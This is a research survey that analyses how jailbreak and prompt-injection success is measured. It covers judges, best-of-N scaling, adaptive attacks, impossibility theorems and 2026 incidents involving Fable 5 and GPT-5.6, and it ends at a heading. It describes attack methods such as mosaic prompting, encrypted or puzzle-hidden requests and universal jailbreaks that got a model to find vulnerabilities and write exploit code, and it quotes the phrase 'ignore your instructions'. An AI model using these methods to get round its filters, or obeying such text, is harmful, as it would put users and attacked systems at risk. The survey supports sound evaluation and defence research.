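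Attacks on language models are also harder to find. An attack on an image classifier follows the gradient of the model's error, but text is made of discrete tokens and no formula measures harm. Automated attacks therefore optimize a proxy, such as the probability that the answer opens with words of agreement, and skilled people still find better attacks by hand. The difficulty of finding attacks also hurts defenders. Adversarial training works on images because PGD comes reasonably close to the worst permitted change at every training step. Nobody can do the same for text, so developers mostly train on attacks they already know.

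Evaluation requires people to read the output and decide whether it is harmful, and to check that the defended model is still useful for an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, so outsiders often cannot repeat a test.

Prompt injection fits the argument less well. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often clear, since an email was either sent or not. But sending an email is wrong only if the user didn't want it sent, so the right behaviour depends on context, as it does with images. No distance measure captures that context, because the attacker can write anything into a web page. Measuring success requires a realistic simulation of an assistant with tools, which takes a lot of work to build.

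Rando and colleagues also consider the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the principle that some outputs are forbidden whatever the input, since each answer may be acceptable on its own.

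Another objection is that researchers could have set an artificial limit for text, such as letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose to study realistic attackers instead. So the lack of a common threat model is partly a choice. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding pick narrow, well-defined problems.

### Who decides that a jailbreak worked?

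Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the usual formal definition. An attacker turns a forbidden request $P$ into a different prompt, the model returns a response $R$, and the jailbreak succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}(R, P)=\text{true}.$$

The function "Judge" takes the original request as an input because the altered prompt may look nothing like it. This function alone determines what counts as a successful attack, and researchers have defined it in very different ways.

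The simplest judge is string matching, in which a program searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be badly misleading. Another group had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

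Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with written scoring rules. It decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it computes

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A response that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for conviction scores $(0.75+0.25)/2=0.5$. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant but nonsensical response with the lowest rating on both.

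Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and compared the judges' scores with the median human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overstated success by an average of 0.484, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. String matching also ranked the attack methods worse than chance. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.394, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

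Attacks that best avoided refusals tended to produce less useful answers. To find out why, Souly and colleagues tried the attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to refuse nothing. The attacks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Altering harmless exam questions in the same ways also lowered GPT-4o's scores. Attacks that get a model to cooperate often make it less competent, so a judge that checks only for cooperation overrates them.

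Two years later, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger gap. They tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. An attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first by string matching, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), but last by StrongREJECT's rules, with 4 in 150 (2.7%). Of the 50 resulting answers they read, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

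Which judge is stricter depends on the attack, so readers cannot simply allow for a strict judge. A third judge, a trained classifier, passed 94 of those 150 translation cases. For another attack, it passed none of the 150 cases, while StrongREJECT's rules passed 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so they could not say which judge was right.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The creators of JADES had also assembled the first set, but JADES did best on both. JailbreakBench's judge, another common one, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that always answered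 "failed" would have scored 78%, because only 73 of those 330 responses were real successes. More than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge labeled successes were failures.

Judges are also models that an attacker can fool, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. But Rando and colleagues point out that a reader without expertise can hardly tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work.

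### Seven models, three rankings

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how the choice of judge affects a comparison between models. They gave seven open models the same 250 prompts and sampled one response per prompt from each model. A language model classified each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. A simpler rule counted a response as a success if it had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

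| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable model by the simple rule and the least vulnerable if only fully harmful responses count. Much of the difference arises because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so a refusal with a curly apostrophe in "can't" could be counted as a success. At least 49 of the 102 successes against the model were refusals of this kind, and without those 49 the attack success rate would be 21.2%.

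The other columns have weaknesses too, so the study is better evidence about judges than about the seven models. The "harmful only" figures rest on 22 responses for Mistral-7B and between one and seven for each of the other models, too few to rank those six reliably. Phi-4-14B was both the judge and one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers, and it read only the first 500 characters of each response. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated the judge against human labels, and an early check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

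### One request or all of them

A success criterion must also specify whether one method has to work for every request. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attack methods on 313 forbidden requests. Against GPT-4o, the best single method had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. When the attacker could use the best method for each request, the average rose to 0.95.

The higher figure, 0.95, supports the claim that some jailbreak exists for nearly every request. A *universal* jailbreak is a stronger result because one method must work for many or all requests in a domain. This matters to an attacker with a long series of questions, who would much rather reuse one method than search for a new one each time. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.95 also comes from making more attempts, since choosing the best of 37 methods requires trying all 37.

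### Success depends on the number of tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p=0.001$, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 1% of the time, and at least one of a thousand about 63% of the time. The attack success rate therefore depends on the number of tries, $N$, even when the model stays the same.

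In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such a curve for several models by submitting many slightly varied versions of 159 harmful requests. They checked apparent successes by hand and counted partial help as success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, on 41% with 100 varied tries per request, and on 78% with 10,000.

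That curve is too flat for a single value of $p$. If every request had the same chance and 41% gave way within 100 tries, fewer than one in $10^{22}$ would survive 10,000 tries. In fact 22% did. The likely reason is that some requests are much harder than others. An invented mixture of easy and hard requests comes far closer to the measurements:

| Tries per request | Every request at 0.505% per try | Half at 1%, half at 0.01% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured |
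|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% (plain wording) |
| 100 | 40% | 32% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% | 78% |

The easy requests fall early, and the later tries are spent mostly on hard ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the two groups with a smooth spread of difficulty, described by a beta distribution. The share of requests that survive $N$ tries is then roughly

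$$C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is small if many requests are very hard. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points. A simpler method was off by about twelve.

Fitting the formula to the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 tries gives $\alpha\approx0.21$. Halving the number of requests that still fail would then take about 25 times as many tries, and about 5% would still fail after ten million. But *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that $\alpha$ is constant. In Biroli's model, $\alpha$ grows slowly with $N$, so the last requests succeed after fewer tries than the formula implies. Biroli tested this on open models up to 10,000 tries, so any figure for ten million is a guess.

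The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues saw a bigger reversal on the model Vicuna, where one attack led another by 64% to 32% but trailed it by 16% to 66% after they changed the number and arrangement of tries. A ranking at one budget is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger in general.

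Trying each request only once can also miss a weakness completely. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 once each, and none succeeded according to any of their three judges. When they sent each request 100 times, half the requests produced a harmful answer at least once by StrongREJECT's rules. The figure was about 42% in an informal reading by hand and 100% by string matching. If every request had the same chance $p$ of succeeding on each try, a 50% rate after 100 tries would mean $p\approx0.007$. A single pass through the 50 requests would then produce no successes about 70% of the time.

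### Where independence fails

More tries help the attacker only if they produce different responses. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, Hughes and colleagues gained almost nothing from repeating a plain request up to 500 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends checking how many responses are distinct before counting $N$ tries as $N$ real attempts. In its own main experiments, nearly all the responses were distinct.

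The way researchers collect data can also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) first described the attempts by Hughes and colleagues as independent, then added that this was "not fully correct" because they had stopped at the first success and drawn their samples in batches of 60.

Real attackers use each failure to improve the next attempt, so their attempts are not independent. Biroli's model excludes attacks that revise a prompt in response to the language model's answers, and the simple formula may badly underestimate these attacks. The developer can also learn from attacks and patch the language model between attempts.

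The judge's mistakes also accumulate with more attempts. In Mu's second set of responses, which contained no refusals, JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes, the lowest rate of the six judges. If such errors were independent and a model gave 100 harmless but cooperative answers to each request, attacks would appear to succeed on 98% of requests. An apparent rise in success with $N$ may therefore be partly due to false positives, unless someone checks the apparent successes by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did.

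Finally, a prompt that works once often fails when reused. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had worked, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. This is a minor obstacle for an attacker who can try again, because trying is cheap. They report that 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most. One defence that had let through only 2% of injections from a fixed set of known attacks let through 96% of the tailored ones. A filter that resisted better than most failed 71% of the time.

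They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of the same scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers succeeded in all of them. The human result counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it, so it reflects a very large amount of human effort.

The fall is far larger than any seen with adversarially trained image networks, whose scores have mostly held up under further attack. It is strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of old attacks means very little. But breaking 12 defences doesn't show that every defence fails. Because the attackers in the study had a large budget, a defence that raised the effort needed for an attack from a minute to a week would still count as broken. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

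### The slots that studies leave empty

Most language-model studies specify A, if only by allowing any text, and many state what the attacker knows. The class F is often less definite than it looks, because a model's name does not fix its behaviour. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The prompts were ordinary personality descriptions that did not mention safety. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Studies normally test models without a system prompt, though deployed models usually have one.

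Studies omit the usefulness requirement U more often than they should. Niloy and Rahaman's best defence, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, cut attack success against Mistral-7B from 50% to 10%, as measured by their simple rule. They did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder made the model refuse.

Many studies report the settings of each attack but don't give the attacks equal budgets, and Xu and colleagues complain that evaluations typically reduce the results to one success rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, along with the number of calls to any other models the attack uses. They also ask researchers to say whether the rate counts responses or requests, since a request that succeeds once in 100 tries has a success rate of 1% if responses are counted and 100% if requests are counted.

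Hardly anyone specifies the rate r at which a model counts as vulnerable, and security fields differ enormously in the rates they accept. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2019) said that cryptographers aim for an attack success rate of $2^{-128}$ and call a scheme broken at $2^{-127}$, while people who secure computer systems aim for $2^{-32}$ and worry at $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. For machine learning, the slide gave a target of one half, and "broken" meant that attacks always worked. A test that tries each of 50 requests once cannot distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand tries from one that fails once in a billion.

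These studies don't need a date T because they report attacks that have already worked, but anyone who uses their results to make a claim about future models needs to specify one.

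## What do the impossibility proofs for language models rule out?

However many defences attackers break, the next one might still hold, so several groups have looked for proofs that cover defences nobody has built yet. Each of their theorems covers a particular kind of defence, but popular accounts have described the results more broadly. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) said that filters like ChatGPT's can never be completely safe. A developer's blog post, *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), cited two papers as formal proofs that prompt injection "cannot be fully solved".

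### A wrapper that rewrites prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Let $X$ be the space of all prompts, with some notion of which prompts are close together. A safety score $f(x)$ measures how far the model's response to prompt $x$ departs from what its developer wants, so a low score is good. Given a threshold $\tau$, a prompt is safe if $f(x)<\tau$, unsafe if $f(x)>\tau$, and on the boundary if $f(x)=\tau$. The wrapper $D$ rewrites prompt $x$ as $D(x)$.

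A developer might want the wrapper to have three properties:

- It is *continuous*, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It *preserves utility*, so $D(x)=x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is *complete*, so $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt.

The theorem is that no wrapper has all three if the score is continuous, the space is connected (all in one piece), and the space contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

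The proof is short. Because the space is connected, some sequence of safe prompts $x_1,x_2,\dots$ closes in on a prompt $z$ that isn't safe. The scores along the sequence are all below $\tau$, so $f(z)$ can't be above $\tau$. It can't be below $\tau$ either, so $f(z)=\tau$. The wrapper leaves every $x_n$ unchanged, and continuity then gives

$$D(z)=\lim D(x_n)=\lim x_n=z.$$

The boundary prompt $z$ passes through unchanged, so the wrapper is not complete. Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but how well the assumptions fit real defences is still in doubt.

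Suppose the prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$. The wrapper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, so continuity requires $D(0.5)=0.5$. Above 0.5, it can use $D(x)=1-x$, which turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.1. Every prompt above 0.5 becomes safe, so completeness fails only at exactly 0.5. A developer who can tolerate a score of 0.5 loses nothing. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they advise developers to set the threshold accordingly.

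A one-dimensional example may understate the defender's difficulty. Suppose instead that the unsafe prompts fill a disc in a plane, with safe prompts all around it. A continuous wrapper must leave the edge of the disc unchanged. The no-retraction theorem from topology then implies that, for every prompt in the disc, there is some input that the wrapper rewrites to that prompt. The wrapper therefore can't eliminate any of the unsafe prompts, including the worst. This failure is much more serious than a single boundary prompt, but it also depends on the wrapper being continuous.

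### The stronger theorems

Two further theorems in the paper limit how quickly things can change. Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the wrapper stretches distances by a factor of at most $K$. Then

$$f(D(x))\ \ge\ \tau-LK\,\text{dist}(x,z).$$

In the one-dimensional example, $L$ and $K$ are both 1, so the prompt at 0.6 must score at least 0.4 after rewriting, and it scores exactly 0.4. The bound keeps rewritten prompts near the threshold, but they may all be safe.

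The other theorem does leave some prompts strictly unsafe. Let $\ell$ be the fastest rate at which the score changes along the moves that the wrapper makes. A prompt stays unsafe after rewriting if

$$f(x)>\tau+\ell(K+1)\,\text{dist}(x,z).$$

No prompt in the example meets this condition, because with $\ell=K=1$ it would require $x-0.5$ to be more than twice itself. More generally, no prompt meets it when $\ell=L$, which happens if the wrapper moves some prompt in the direction where the score changes fastest. The theorem mainly applies to wrappers that move prompts in directions that hardly affect the score.

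Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, which sorted prompts into cells by how indirectly they ask for something and how much authority they invoke. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. The first wrapper left prompts unchanged, so all 66 stayed unsafe. The second moved prompts almost exactly sideways on the map. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did; 65 other cells were also unsafe. But a simulated wrapper that could make prompts jump up to eight cells left no unsafe cells. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only continuous wrappers.

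### Rejecting a prompt instead of rewriting it

A defense can easily give up continuity. In the one-dimensional example, let $D(x)=x$ below 0.5 and $D(x)=0$ from 0.5 upwards, where prompt 0 might ask the model to decline politely. This defense leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every response safe. It jumps at 0.5, as a classifier that accepts or rejects prompts is supposed to. A filter that returns a fixed refusal without calling the model isn't a wrapper.

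The introduction to *The Defense Trilemma* lists input classifiers among the defences that share the wrapper's structure, but the paper's statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers, along with blocklists, output filters, safety training and human review. The project's website likewise describes a hard rejecter as what a developer gets by giving up continuity. These exclusions cover most of the defences developers use. A perfect rejecter would need the correct score for every prompt. Real classifiers get some prompts wrong, which is probably the main reason they fail, and the theorem does not address these errors.

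Continuity is also a strange assumption for text, because prompts are separate strings with nothing between them. Bhatt and colleagues handle this by drawing a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. If the only real prompts near the threshold have scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the guaranteed failure at 0.5 may not correspond to any real prompt.

They therefore also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, with no notion of closeness. If the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and never sends two prompts to the same result, it can't make any unsafe prompt safe. Suppose there are seven safe prompts and three unsafe ones. The safe prompts already take up all seven safe results, so an unsafe prompt can only become safe by being sent to the same result as a safe one. But a wrapper that replaces a request for bomb instructions with a harmless request is meant to do exactly that.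 The finite version allows a perfect defence and shows only that it must discard information. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that any system for recording attacks has to record prompts before the wrapper rewrites them.

### Bringing out a rare persona

An earlier theorem concerns the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved text generator $P_+$ and a badly behaved one $P_-$:

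$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ small. A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues the text in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have produced it. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, and the bad component is 100 times as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of the attacker's prompt. After three sentences, the odds that the prompt came from the bad component are about even, and after a fourth they are about 100 to 1.

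The theorem gives a prompt length that is always enough. If each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$ on average, there is a prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's expected behaviour score within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's, or lower. With $\beta=5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=10^{-9}$, that is about five sentences. Making the bad component another billion times rarer adds only about four. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved adds between one and two. Safety training that makes bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it therefore offers surprisingly little protection in this model.

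To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and had it write prompts for the original model. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. So an attacker who can imitate the bad component can find the prompts that exist according to the theory. But the experiment involved personality traits and political attitudes, so it doesn't show that a few sentences would extract dangerous technical instructions.

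Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that has a non-zero probability, within the limits of their framework. The framework divides the model into a good and a bad component. The bad one must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, and must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. This describes something more like a hidden persona than a random glitch. If a model produces a harmful sentence once in a million times whatever the prompt, the behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and assumes that the prompt can be as long as the formula requires. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could, in theory, protect a well-aligned model.

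### Outputs that a filter cannot judge

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments against filters that read a model's output and block forbidden content. The first uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. If a model writes code, no filter can always tell correctly whether the code is malware. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory.

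Undecidability also doesn't prevent a filter from being safe, because a filter can block every program it cannot verify. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any output, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and no permitted ones exists if and only if some procedure can always decide whether an output is permitted. If no such procedure exists, a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Whether that filter would still be useful depends on which outputs it blocks, which the theorem doesn't settle.

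In the second argument, a user tells the model to encrypt its answer, and the filter sees only the encrypted text. If the user might know any code, any harmless-looking output could stand for a forbidden one, and a consistent filter must either allow everything or block everything. This result holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the user's instructions.

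The third argument, called mosaic prompting, is the most practical. An attacker who wants a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, can use separate conversations to request an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each answer may be acceptable on its own. In the extreme case, the filter permits only the outputs "yes" and "no", and the attacker extracts a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 questions.

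Mosaic prompting works only for someone who knows how the pieces fit together. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model doesn't reveal anything dangerous by being willing to print any letter of the alphabet. The argument also changes the criterion for a successful attack from the model producing a forbidden output to the user assembling a forbidden result. A filter that judges each output separately can't prevent that, but a provider that monitors all of a user's conversations might. Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls for this sort of reason.

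### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually want filters to be cheap, so they often use a small model to guard a large one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed how an attacker could exploit the difference. Their method uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator picks two large secret primes $p$ and $q$, publishes $n=pq$ and a number $r$, and sets the task of computing

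$$r^{2^t}\bmod n.$$

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with $r$ and square $t$ times in a row, taking the remainder each time, and extra processors don't help. The creator, who knows them, can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, solving the puzzle takes ten squarings. The creator works out that $2^{10}=1024$ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 60, and computes $2^4=16$. Both get 16, but with large primes and a large $t$ the creator does far less work.

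The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt. To do so, the attacker has a language model write the prompt, but replaces the random numbers that pick its words with the puzzle and the encrypted request, disguised to look random. The prompt then reads like any other. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter can't even tell such prompts from innocent ones.

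Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model that no fast filter can guard, and unlike most existence proofs, theirs includes an efficient method of attack. The proof's weakness is that they construct this model themselves, by adding the decoding procedure to a model that already obeys harmful requests. They grant that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem refutes the idea that one fast filter could make every model safe, which matters to a regulator who cannot inspect a company's models. It doesn't show that any particular model on the market is impossible to guard.

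In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) answer that real models do something similar. They cite a follow-up by Fairoze and colleagues, who jailbroke several commercial models, including Gemini 2.5, by hiding requests behind simpler puzzles. This makes the construction look less artificial, though a successful attack on today's models is a different kind of evidence from a proof.

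Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about output filters, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, the model hides a locked message in an ordinary-looking answer. The harm appears only when somebody unlocks the message, which takes more computation than the filter has available. Both the model and the measure of harm are specially constructed. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety should get at least as many resources as capability. The theorems support giving filters more computing power and access to the model's internals, but they don't establish that exact ratio for ordinary models.

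### The price in usefulness

Newer work on prompt injection focuses on the usefulness requirement U. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) start from a theory of privacy in which context determines where information should go. They argue that an attacker can always invent a context that makes a forbidden action look legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules will block actions that really are legitimate. For example, an email might tell an assistant that the accountant has a new address and wants the invoices sent there. This is sometimes true, so an assistant that never believes it will fail users whose accountant really has a new address.

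This argument is probably the most realistic, but it is less formal than the others and assumes that the assistant must decide from material an attacker can forge. An assistant that telephones the accountant at a number already on file is not limited to such material, though the call causes some delay.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (ICML 2026) measured a related tradeoff. If someone asks a model to translate an email containing the words "ignore your instructions", the model should translate those words, not obey them or leave them out. The paper's benchmark distinguishes these three responses. Across a range of models, the strongest defences often achieved security by suppressing harmless text that looked like instructions. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that the usual tests miss this because they check only whether the attack failed and whether the response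 was still useful. The paper calls the tradeoff inevitable, but measurements on existing models can't establish that for future ones.

### From the theorems to "never"

The table compares the main theorems with the form of the claim set out at the beginning.

| Result | What it fixes | What it leaves open or unlimited | Existence, finding or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | One continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged | The attacker's knowledge and budget; how bad behaviour at the threshold is | Existence |
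| Wolf and colleagues | A model with a persistent bad component; the next sentence as the success criterion | Prompt length; usefulness | Existence, and finding if the attacker can imitate the component |
| Glukhov and colleagues, codes | A filter that sees only outputs; a model that can apply any code | Which codes the user knows | Existence |
| Glukhov and colleagues, mosaic prompts | A filter that judges each output separately | The number of conversations; the attacker's expertise | Finding; harm depends on what the attacker already knows |
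| Ball and colleagues, input filters | A filter much faster than the model, which must accept innocent prompts | Which model, since they construct it | Finding |
| Ball and colleagues, output filters | A filter with limited computing time | Which model and which measure of harm | Existence of hidden harm, by a constructed measure |

To support the claim that language models can never be secured, a theorem would have to cover every useful system, including its training, filters and monitoring, and show that an attacker with a realistic budget succeeds at some stated rate. None of these theorems does this. If the budget is unlimited, the claim becomes almost trivial, because even a program that prints random letters will eventually print bomb instructions, and nobody would call it insecure for that reason.

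*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes a more limited point, that no method can certify, from the cases it has examined, that a program has no exploits. This is a good reason to distrust a clean test record. But being unable to prove that a system is secure doesn't amount to proving that it is insecure, and people rely on plenty of software that no one can prove secure.

The theorems rule out some promises a company might want to make. A filter that uses much less computation than the model cannot guard every possible model. If the rules are undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden answer must also block some permitted ones. Making a bad persona rare may not be enough if a short prompt can bring it back.

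A defender can avoid each theorem by giving something up, such as continuity, low computation or a few legitimate requests. But a system that makes all these sacrifices at once might not remain useful. A large filter that reads every conversation, rejects whatever it can't verify and limits the length of prompts might be too slow or too restrictive for anyone to want. None of these theorems establishes whether the combined loss is tolerable, which is a question about U.

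## Why were the same language models judged both broken and secure in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released its newest language model, Claude Fable 5, the US government forced the company to withdraw it because of a reported jailbreak. On 29 July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard on which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were the two best-defended models. British government testers, however, had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of their testing. These findings can all be true because each tester assumed a different attacker and defined success differently.

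### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

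Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that weaker models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in these conclusions.

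The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the situation a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

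### Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, along with its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which summarises AISI's findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, and often needed only hours to develop them. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

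AISI's testers had information that real attackers lack: the conversation monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they appeared. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and fixed them before launch, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% with the jailbreak in the first campaign and 0% after further fixes. The same attack therefore succeeded 83%, 10% or 0% of the time, depending on whether "GPT-5.6" means the bare model, the system in early testing or the system at launch. In a separate test without the surrounding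 safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

### A leaderboard and 7,826 requests

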